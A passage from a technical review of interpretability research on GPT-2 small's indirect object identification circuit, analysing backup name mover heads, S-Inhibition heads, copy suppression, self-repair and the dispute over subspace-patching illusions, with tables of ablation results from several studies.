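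A larger fall is not necessarily better evidence that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the heads chosen by the intact gradient estimate produced a fall of 1.36, although none of them was a backup. A negative head can have this effect. If it normally lowers the answer's score by 1 and would stop doing so after the name movers are removed, freezing it keeps the score down. This probably also explains why freezing the heads whose direct contribution changed most produced a fall of 1.62, since that set repeatedly included the negative head L10H7. Freezing shows that a head's response matters, but only looking at what the head writes can show whether it replaced a name mover or stopped opposing one.

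The falls also account for only part of the recovery. The name movers contributed 2.52, but removing them caused a fall of only 0.28, so other components made up about 2.24. Freezing the top eight heads by growth removes 0.90 of that, or 40%, and freezing the published backups removes a quarter. The rest may come from heads outside these sets, including heads that compensate for the freezing itself.

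Two further checks suggest using the growth score to make a shortlist. Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time to measure how much of the recovery each carried, then compared this with the head's growth on separate prompts. For the name movers, the rank correlation was positive but only 0.20. They also compared the effect of removing the name movers and the top eight heads by growth with that of removing the name movers and the published backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on the average prompt. This is not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads, and it is large relative to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. The paper calls this a close match, a description better supported by the output probabilities, where the divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

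The method has also had mixed results in other models. In eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues used four induction heads as the group and removed them along with the ten heads with the most growth. Removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But in three of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the ten heads by their effect in the intact model did even more damage.

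### One backup at a time

The group results do not show which of the eight backups respond to the loss of the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's response on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing head outputs with those from a matched ABC prompt. In the table, damage is the fall in the logit difference when that head alone is removed, and change is the head's cross-interaction with the name movers as a group.

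| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Damage, name movers intact | Damage, name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Writes both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
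| L11H9 | Writes both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L11H2 | Mostly writes the wrong name | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers contribute about the same amount after the name movers are removed. L10H1 and L10H10 contribute about 0.1 both before and after, so on this measure they work in parallel with the name movers. L9H0 contributes almost nothing before or after. L9H7 is the clearest parallel head. It contributes more to the answer in the intact model than any other head on the list, and its contribution rises only slightly after the removal.

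L10H2 comes closest to the usual idea of a backup, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H9 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. L10H6 fits only partly, because it already contributes 0.18 before gaining another 0.10.

L11H2 has by far the largest cross-interaction, but it doesn't fit either description. It lowers the score when the name movers are present and raises it when they are removed, so part of the +0.596 comes from L11H2 no longer lowering the score. L11H2 also shows why the whole group has to be removed at once. With only L9H9 removed, its cross-interaction was +0.008, and an investigator who tested only that pair would have dismissed it. L10H7 changes even more, though it is not on the list because it is a negative name mover. Removing it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 without the name movers.

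Growth ranks the published backups highly, although several of them barely change here. The two studies measured different things. Growth counts changes in the probability of any token, and Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's effect lay along the difference between the two names. A backup that raises the logits of both names equally, making words such as "the" or "him" less likely, would grow a great deal on their measure without changing the logit difference. Gong and colleagues also replaced outputs with zero on a single template, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled across all the published templates.

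A small change for one head also does not rule out redundancy within the group. If L10H10 and L10H6 can both fill in for the name movers, removing L10H10 alone does little damage because L10H6 still fills in. One can test for this by repeating the procedure with L10H6 and L10H2, which do respond, added to the removed group, and checking whether L10H10 and L10H1 then matter more.

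## Testing for joint dependence: the S-Inhibition heads and the heads that supply them

A name mover or backup can copy "Mary" only if it attends to that name, which depends on heads in earlier layers. Testing whether each head in such a chain is useless without the others takes two kinds of experiment. Path patching finds which head supplies which, and joint removal measures how much of one head's effect disappears when the other is gone. Both are needed because two unconnected heads can be jointly necessary if a later component needs both, and a head can receive another's output without depending on it much.

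### Into the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the name movers through their queries at END. They left out the values because the name movers seem to copy whatever name they attend to. The keys at "Mary" were also unpromising, because a head can attend only to the current and earlier positions, so nothing at "Mary" can reflect a repetition that comes later in the sentence.

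Wang and colleagues used each earlier head as sender and the name movers' queries as receivers. Four heads significantly lowered the logit difference when patched from the ABC prompt: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The paper plots this shift but gives no number for it. Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-Inhibition heads because they normally keep attention away from the subject.

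The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51 from END, but they reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". Information about the first "John" must therefore already be present at the second when the S-Inhibition heads read it.

### Two ways to detect a repeated name

The next receivers were the values of the S-Inhibition heads at the second "John". Four heads had a significant effect through them: L0H1 and L3H0, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and L5H5 and L6H9, which attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first. Patching into the keys added L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9. Through the keys, L0H1 and L3H0 had the opposite of their effect through the values. No head had a significant effect through the queries.

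To find what the induction heads depend on, Wang and colleagues patched into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". This identified two previous token heads, L2H2 and L4H11. A repeated name therefore affects the S-Inhibition heads by two routes, a direct route through the duplicate token heads and an induction route through the previous token heads and then the induction heads.

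The induction route fails if either of its two links is missing. The routes appear to stay separate until they reach the S-Inhibition heads, because patching into the induction heads' queries showed no significant contribution from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues did not analyze the weights to confirm that the duplicate token heads match identical names, and they did not establish how the induction heads' output comes to act as a position signal.

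### Thirty-six pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the four-run test on every pairing of one of the four S-Inhibition heads with one of the nine heads that supply them. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The last column below is the sum of each row's four cross-interactions.

| Supplying head | Noising effect | Denoising effect | With L7H3 | With L7H9 | With L8H6 | With L8H10 | Sum |
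|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 (duplicate token) | 0.181 | −0.142 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 | −0.147 |
| L0H10 (duplicate token) | 0.172 | −0.012 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 | −0.181 |
| L3H0 (duplicate token) | 0.544 | 0.000 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 | −0.446 |
| L2H2 (previous token) | 0.059 | −0.008 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.060 |
| L4H11 (previous token) | 0.451 | 0.001 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 | −0.495 |
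| L5H5 (induction) | 1.082 | 0.020 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 | −1.013 |
| L5H8 (induction) | 0.106 | 0.001 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 | −0.223 |
| L5H9 (induction) | 0.380 | 0.006 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 | −0.402 |
| L6H9 (induction) | 0.443 | 0.001 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 | −0.520 |

Removing L5H5 does 1.08 damage to the intact model and 0.58 when L8H6 has already been removed. If L5H5 were useless without L8H6, the second figure would be zero and their cross-interaction would be −1.08 instead of −0.503. So even the most dependent pair is only partly dependent, which makes sense because L5H5 also supplies the other three S-Inhibition heads.

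The sums suggest that the supplying heads depend much more on the four S-Inhibition heads as a group than on any one of them. For eight of the nine supplying heads, the sum is between 81% and 117% of the head's noising effect, so if only pairs interacted, removing all four S-Inhibition heads would leave these eight with little effect. For L5H8, the sum is twice the noising effect. This calculation is only suggestive because the change in a head's effect after four others are removed contains 15 interaction terms, and the table gives only the four pair terms. Removing all four S-Inhibition heads, then also removing each supplying head separately, would measure the total change directly.

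A floor in the measure probably doesn't explain the negative values. Removing L5H5 and L8H6 together lowers the score by 1.79, while removing the whole circuit lowers it by 4.75, so the score could have fallen much further.

With noising, all nine supplying heads rank among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads. With denoising, only L5H5 remains in the top 26, and the effects of the other eight are within 0.02 of zero. We would expect this of heads that need partners, but the prompts also contribute to it. The ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring L5H5 may well restore a signal about which position to avoid, but the name movers still have no "Mary" to copy, so the logit difference can hardly change. Zhang and Nanda's experiment, described earlier, supports this explanation. When the corrupted prompt still contained both names, restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought back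 the full logit difference. A near-zero denoising effect with ABC prompts therefore shows that a head depends on something else, which may be the names in the prompt as well as other heads.

### Are the two routes redundant with each other?

Two chains can be redundant even if each chain needs all of its own links. If either chain were enough to detect the repeated name, removing the other would do little harm. Wang and colleagues published the scores needed to check this, although they collected them for another purpose. They ran the circuit alone, removed a whole class of heads, and then put those heads back one at a time. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in this series.

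| Class | Score without the class | Loss | Score with one head put back | Gains added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.60 | 2.02 | L0H1: 1.90, L0H10: 1.66, L3H0: 1.05 | 2.81 |
| Previous token | 1.31 | 1.31 | L4H11: 2.28, L2H2: 1.75 | 1.41 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 1.65 | L5H5: 2.12, L6H9: 1.46 | 1.64 (two of four heads) |
| S-Inhibition | 0.24 | 2.38 | L8H10: 1.01, L7H9: 0.92, L8H6: 0.86, L7H3: 0.43 | 2.26 |

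Removing the duplicate token heads lowers the circuit's score by 77%, and removing the induction heads lowers it by 63%, so neither route can fully replace the other. They could still be partly redundant, but testing this requires the score without both routes, which the published table does not contain. In absolute terms, the two losses add up to 3.67, so the cross-interaction would be positive, indicating redundancy, only if removing both routes pushed the score below −1.05. There is no obvious reason why a circuit with no information about which name is repeated would favour the wrong one so strongly. If removing both routes instead lowers the score about as much as removing the S-Inhibition heads they supply, the cross-interaction is 2.38 − 3.67 = −1.29, which suggests that the circuit depends on the routes jointly rather than redundantly.

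These scores come from the circuit in isolation, where heads outside it could not compensate. That probably matters little here, because Wang and colleagues found only small gaps between the circuit and the full model when they removed one class of heads at a time from both.

Restoring any one of the three duplicate token heads recovers so much that the three separate gains add up to more than the loss from removing all three, which is a sign of redundancy. The four runs on the two previous token heads gave 2.62 with both heads, 2.28 without L2H2, 1.75 without L4H11 and 1.31 without either. The cross-interaction between the heads is +0.10, so they are close to additive. Duplicate detection therefore seems to use interchangeable heads in the direct route and roughly additive heads at the start of the induction route, with strong dependence between the routes.

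### What the S-Inhibition heads send

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name (the token signal) or from a particular place in the sentence (the position signal). To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but preserves the token signal. Using random names in the same arrangement preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses both. The table shows the logit difference for the original sentence after each replacement.

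| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, but reversing the token signal is not. Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

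Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and a random token counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The corners of the table also give a four-run test of the two signals, one that reverses each signal instead of removing it. Reversing the position signal lowers the score by 4.54, reversing the token signal lowers it by 1.78, and reversing both lowers it by 6.71. The cross-interaction is +0.39, about 6% of the joint effect, so the signals are close to additive, even though the same four heads carry both and depend heavily on the heads that supply them.

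The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John", which the S-Inhibition heads attend to directly. Wang and colleagues patched both classes of head together, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the position signal each class carries.

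The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position. Replacing the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the occurrences barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

The position signal has two main values, since "Mary" comes either first or second. A single direction in the model's activations could therefore represent it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for such a direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found that this kind of search can give misleading results.

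Let a be a component's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the prompt with the first two names swapped. For a direction v of length 1, subspace patching changes only the part of a that lies along v:

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch changes the answer as intended. They applied it at END to the residual stream after layer 8 and to the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP. A reduction above 100% in the table means the logit difference became negative on average.

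| What they replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot reach the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The residual stream direction looks like the real position signal. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78). The MLP direction is more puzzling because replacing part of the activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it.

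A small network shows how this can happen. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second has no effect because it is always zero. Patching along the direction halfway between these two neurons, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses variation in the first neuron to activate the second, although the original network uses neither. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway and say it creates the illusion that the component stores the signal.

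This can easily happen in an MLP, because the layer's 3,072 hidden neurons feed only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

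Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a direction the model really uses can also have a part that never reaches the output. In the small network, the third neuron carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so by that test the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

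The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remaining vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the effect look even more illusory, but with Makelov and colleagues' patching formula, the output is then exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction gives the same result, because only one direction in the hidden layer can affect this network's single output. Neither version of the test therefore identifies the correct direction in the small network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP has 768 output dimensions.

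The other disagreement is about the measure. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failed search, given that the model gets 91.6% right. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the logit difference in their original paper, arguing that circuits often have several contributors and that three components that each remove half of the logit difference would together reverse it. For questions about joint effects, the logit difference is the better measure, because counting changed answers misses effects too small to change an answer on their own.

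Wu and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the MLP carries almost no position information, so the two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about how GPT-2 small works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because a similar direction probably exists in every MLP between two communicating components.

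Dormant pathways and backup heads both seem inactive until an intervention. A backup head responds to the absence of another head through the model's own later computation, whereas a dormant pathway is opened by an unusual activation that the patch itself creates. Researchers who find a possible backup by subspace patching should therefore check that it also responds when they remove the main component and insert nothing into the suspected backup.

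### The four heads as a group

L7H3 and L7H9 cannot influence each other, and neither can L8H6 and L8H10. The layer 7 heads could influence the layer 8 heads, mainly by writing at END, where the layer 8 heads form their queries. But since Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the S-Inhibition heads' queries, the four probably work mostly in parallel. If so, any dependence between them would arise later, for example in the name movers' attention.

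Wu and colleagues trained a direction to change the position signal in the outputs of different sets of layer 8 heads. They interpret the results as evidence that the heads in this layer must act together.

| Where they changed the position signal | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Any single head in layer 8 | 0% |
| L8H6 and L8H10 together | below 20% |
| Attention output of layer 8 | about 48% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | about 69% |

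Heads whose effects simply add would give a similar pattern. Reversing the position signal in all four S-Inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 4.54, from a starting average of 3.55. If the heads contributed equally and did not interact, reversing one would lower it by about 1.1 and reversing two by about 2.3, which would change few answers.

The class table above suggests that the S-Inhibition heads' effects are roughly additive. Individually, the heads restore 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.19 of the circuit's score. These gains add up to 2.26, close to the group's total of 2.38. If each head needed the others, it would have restored almost nothing by itself.

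The result for the full model is similar but rougher. Replacing the four outputs with those from a random IOI sentence would keep the position signal in half the cases and reverse it in the other half. With a random name, the average score would be (2.45 − 1.96) / 2, or about 0.25, so the joint damage would be 3.30. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, the four single removals did 0.51, 0.99, 1.21 and 0.96 damage, a total of 3.67. The joint damage minus this total is −0.37, which suggests mild joint dependence, although the two experiments used different replacements. A difference near zero could also hide positive and negative interactions that cancel.

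Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not report cross-interactions between the S-Inhibition heads. A four-run test on each of the six pairs would measure them. For the four pairs that span both layers, the freezing test used on the backups can then distinguish parallel from serial dependence. This test removes the layer 7 head again but freezes the layer 8 head at its normal output. If the pair has a negative cross-interaction and freezing leaves the damage unchanged, the two heads work in parallel and a later component depends on both. If freezing greatly reduces the damage, the layer 8 head depends on the layer 7 head's output.

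## Why the output recovers after a removal

In the intact model, the three name movers add about 2.5 to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only about 0.3. The logit difference could recover because backup heads take over from the name movers, because a head that normally lowers it does so less, or because the final layer normalisation enlarges what the other components have written. Only the first explanation would mean that the name movers have a substitute.

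### Three causes and how to test for them

In each of the invented models below, head A contributes 2.0 to the intact model's score of 3.0. Removing A would leave 1.0 if nothing else changed, but the score falls only to 2.0. B is a later head, and the divisor is the number that the final normalisation divides the residual stream by.

| Cause of the recovery | B's direct contribution, before → after A's removal | Score without A | Without A, B frozen | Without A, divisor fixed | Score without B only |
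|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup writes more | 0 → +1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Opposing head writes less | −1.0 → 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Normalisation rescales | +0.5 → +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Removing B from the intact model distinguishes a backup head from an opposing one. The score doesn't change if B is a backup and rises if B was lowering it. Freezing B at its intact output gives the same result in both cases. Holding the divisor at its intact value tests for rescaling. In the last row, B writes the same output as before, but its direct contribution doubles because a smaller divisor enlarges every contribution. Someone who looked only for growing contributions would mistake B for a backup.

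In a real model all three can happen at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, split the recovery of a logit into parts:

recovery = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

= changes in later heads' direct effects + changes in later MLPs' direct effects + remainder

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the recovery is 0.3. Every direct effect in the formula uses the intact run's divisor, so the remainder is the part due to rescaling. The formula does not separate backups from opposing heads, since both belong to the sum over later heads. To separate them, one has to look at the sign of each head's contribution. If a head's contribution goes from −0.4 to +0.2, 0.4 of the change is lost opposition and 0.2 is new support.

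### The Hydra effect

After Wang and colleagues described backup heads, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared every layer's direct contribution to the top answer before and after the replacement.

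In the main example in "The Hydra Effect", removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs changed in the same runs. Many of them normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

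*The Hydra Effect* includes a toy version of the two mechanisms. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f:

Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

Backup: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both. The four-run test, with u = 1, gives:

| | Both intact | x removed | f removed | Both removed | Cross-interaction |
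|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The cross-interactions are identical, so only the run without f distinguishes the two.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their models included GPT-2 small. For many heads in later layers, the output recovered after the removal, but usually only in part, and the amount varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

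They traced part of the recovery to individual neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, they removed L30H8 on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. On over 40% of those tokens, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the most responsive neurons had mostly been suppressing the correct token, and they suppressed it less after the removal. These neurons varied from token to token, and none was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A study that measures only heads will miss this part of the recovery. These figures describe general text, so the size of the effect on IOI would have to be measured separately.

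### What the final normalisation can and cannot do

The divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream (after subtracting its mean). Heads that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The divisor then shrinks from S to S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

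The same formula holds for the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.1. After the removal, the logit difference is (3.0 − 0.5) × 1.1 = 2.75, so rescaling alone recovers half of the loss. If S/S′ were 1.25, the result would be 3.125, and removing a useful head would seem to help.

The replacement value affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that it shrank on about 91% of relevant tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, after they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the recovery, which is a different quantity, and they advise against treating the figure as precise.

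On IOI, rescaling can't be the main cause. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the name movers contributed 2.52 to an intact score of 2.57, leaving 0.05 for everything else. If the divisor were the only thing that had changed after their removal, it would have had to enlarge that 0.05 about 46 times to produce the observed 2.29. Rescaling also multiplies both names' logits by the same positive number, so apart from a constant offset it can't change which name the model prefers. It can only enlarge a recovery that heads and MLPs have started.

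Rescaling makes backups harder to find. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search with the normalisation divisors fixed at their intact values, the AUC for recovering the published backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so much of the apparent growth in those other heads had been rescaling, as in the last row of the first table. In four larger models judging true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, the task and the type of removal.

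### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7 is the strongest opposing head in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it does much the same thing on ordinary text, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. L10H7 attends from the current position to the earlier "love", because its query reflects what the model is predicting and matches the key at that word.
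3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

On IOI, the layer 9 name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that token's logit. The head looks harmful there only because the token it suppresses is the right answer. On general web text, it lowers the model's average loss.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues simulated L10H7 attending fully to a single token, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. When they built a query from the prediction of a token, it matched that token's own key best for 95.7% of the vocabulary. They also stripped the head down to this mechanism, keeping only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly and only the part of its output that suppressed those tokens. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of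 the original's direct effect on the output probabilities. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the mechanism operates or how strongly.

Copy suppression produces a recovery without any substitute. Once the name movers are gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before layer 10, L10H7 has less to suppress, and the logit difference rises. To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's direct contribution before and after removing the name movers:

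share of head c = (after − before) for c / sum of (after − before) over all later components

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. This figure is somewhat ambiguous because the main text describes removing all three name movers, while the caption of the accompanying plot mentions only those in layer 9. It is still consistent with Gong and colleagues' later finding that the published backups supplied only about half of the recovery.

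If this account is right, anything that weakens the prediction of "Mary" should also weaken the negative heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by removing L8H6, one of the S-Inhibition heads that steer the name movers towards "Mary". The table shows the damage from removing each negative head, so a negative number means that removing the head helps.

| Head | Intact model | Without L8H6 | Cross-interaction with L8H6 |
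|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| L11H10 | −0.83 | −0.41 | +0.42 |

Removing L8H6 halves both effects.

Removing the name movers themselves goes further and turns L10H7 into a head that helps (+0.27). Copy suppression alone would only move its effect towards zero, so the change of sign needs further explanation. One possibility is that without the name movers, L10H7 attends more to "John" and suppresses that name instead. Its attention pattern in that run would show whether this happens.

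### Why the backups write more

When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend to her more and the backups attend to her less. McDougall and colleagues established this from the weights, by following a name mover's output into the queries of later heads. Removing the name movers therefore has opposite effects on the two groups' attention but the same effect on the score:

| Head | Attention to "Mary" after the removal | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
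|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Falls | Lowers her logit |
| Backup name mover | Rises | Raises her logit |

Backup heads and negative heads don't seem to respond to the same signal. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the name movers' output, deleted the part that raises the logit of "Mary", and fed the rest into the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded about as much as before, so they must be using some other part of the name movers' output. Even for the negative heads, the prediction of "Mary" explained only part of the response.

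Rushing and Nanda suggest that the name movers also write a signal that the copying is done, and that later heads able to copy names, the backup heads, copy less when they read it. In support, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. But that input lacks everything the heads and MLPs in between wrote, so the result can't show that a single signal was responsible. Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative and note that previous token and induction heads do not appear to have backups of this kind.

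### Every removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler description that covers both kinds of head. In their view, later heads already respond to the strength of the name movers' signal, and a removal reveals this response by changing the strength, without switching anything on.

To test this, they paired each IOI prompt with the same sentence with its two names exchanged. Let a be a name mover's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. They then set the activation to intermediate values:

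activation(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + (λ/2) × (a − a′)

The dose λ is +1 in the intact model and −1 when the name mover has its activation from the partner prompt. At 0 the activation is halfway between, and favours neither name. With the name movers at a given dose, a later head's contribution E is the amount by which the logit difference falls when that head gets its output from the partner prompt, in a run with the corresponding dose. The proposed law is a straight line:

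E(λ) = own + slope × λ

A negative slope means the head contributes more to the answer as the name movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call a head with a negative slope a counterweight and a head with a positive slope a relay.

They dosed L9H6 and L9H9 together on 300 pairs of prompts and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, which means that lowering the dose from +1 to 0 raised its contribution by 0.886. The next steepest was L11H2 at −0.127. L10H0, usually classed as a main name mover, had a slope of −0.055, so it also responds a little like a backup to the two heads in layer 9. The slopes of L10H1 and L10H6 were too small to distinguish from zero.

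The contribution of the remaining head, L11H10, fell and then rose as the dose changed, instead of following a line. L10H7 sits between the name movers and L11H10, so Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment with L10H7 dosed as well. The response of L11H10 became almost linear. A line now explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%, and its slope went from −0.070 to −0.270. Copy suppression is a natural explanation, because L10H7 suppresses "Mary" less as the name movers weaken, so the prediction that reaches layer 11 changes less than the dose does.

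The heads' weights provide some independent support. Across the ten heads, the size of a head's slope had a correlation of 0.82 with how well the name movers' output aligned with that head's query weights, and no clear correlation with alignment to its key or value weights. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers change where later heads attend, but ten heads is a small sample.

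### Does anything switch on?

The gradual response is evidence that the backups don't stay off until the name movers fail completely. Ahmad and colleagues left doses of +½ and −½ out of the fit, and the results at those doses were close to the fitted line. The backups' steady growth in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also supports this.

This evidence does not establish that nothing is switched on. A head with own = 0.1 and slope = −0.1 follows the law exactly, contributing 0 at a dose of +1 and 0.1 at a dose of 0. It does nothing in the intact model and starts helping when the name movers lose their signal, which is what most people mean by a backup. A negative slope also does not imply that a head normally works against the answer. In the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, L10H7 and L11H2 work against the right answer in the intact model, but L10H2 and L11H9 contribute slightly to it.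 The term "counterweight" therefore covers two causes of recovery that a study of redundancy needs to distinguish.

Averaging abrupt responses could also produce a straight line. If a head switched on at a dose of +0.5 on some prompts, 0 on others and −0.5 on others, its average response over 300 pairs would change gradually. Plotting single prompts would show whether the individual responses are abrupt or gradual.

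L11H2 is harder to explain as a proportional response, because its effect changes a great deal when all three name movers are removed but hardly at all when only L9H9 is removed. L9H9 is the strongest name mover, so a response proportional to the lost signal should have been clearly visible. L11H2 may have a threshold, or the layer 10 heads may have made up for the loss before it reached layer 11, as they seem to do for L11H10. Gradually scaling down all three name movers while holding the other layer 10 heads fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

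The experiment can also miss some backups. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, but they copy a name in both prompts. Whatever their outputs have in common, including any signal that a name has been copied, stays the same at every dose. A backup that responds to that signal would show no change across doses but would still respond when someone removes the name movers. McDougall and colleagues' evidence that backups respond to something other than the prediction of "Mary" makes this a real possibility.

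Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The intermediate doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show a smooth response without singling out a line. In the four larger models, a curve predicted them better.
- Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off, and most of the heads depart from their lines.
- The intact run has a large influence on the fit. Without it, two of the later heads no longer pass the test, and L8H10, which the name movers cannot affect, does.
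- With a different reference convention, all ten heads pass instead of seven.

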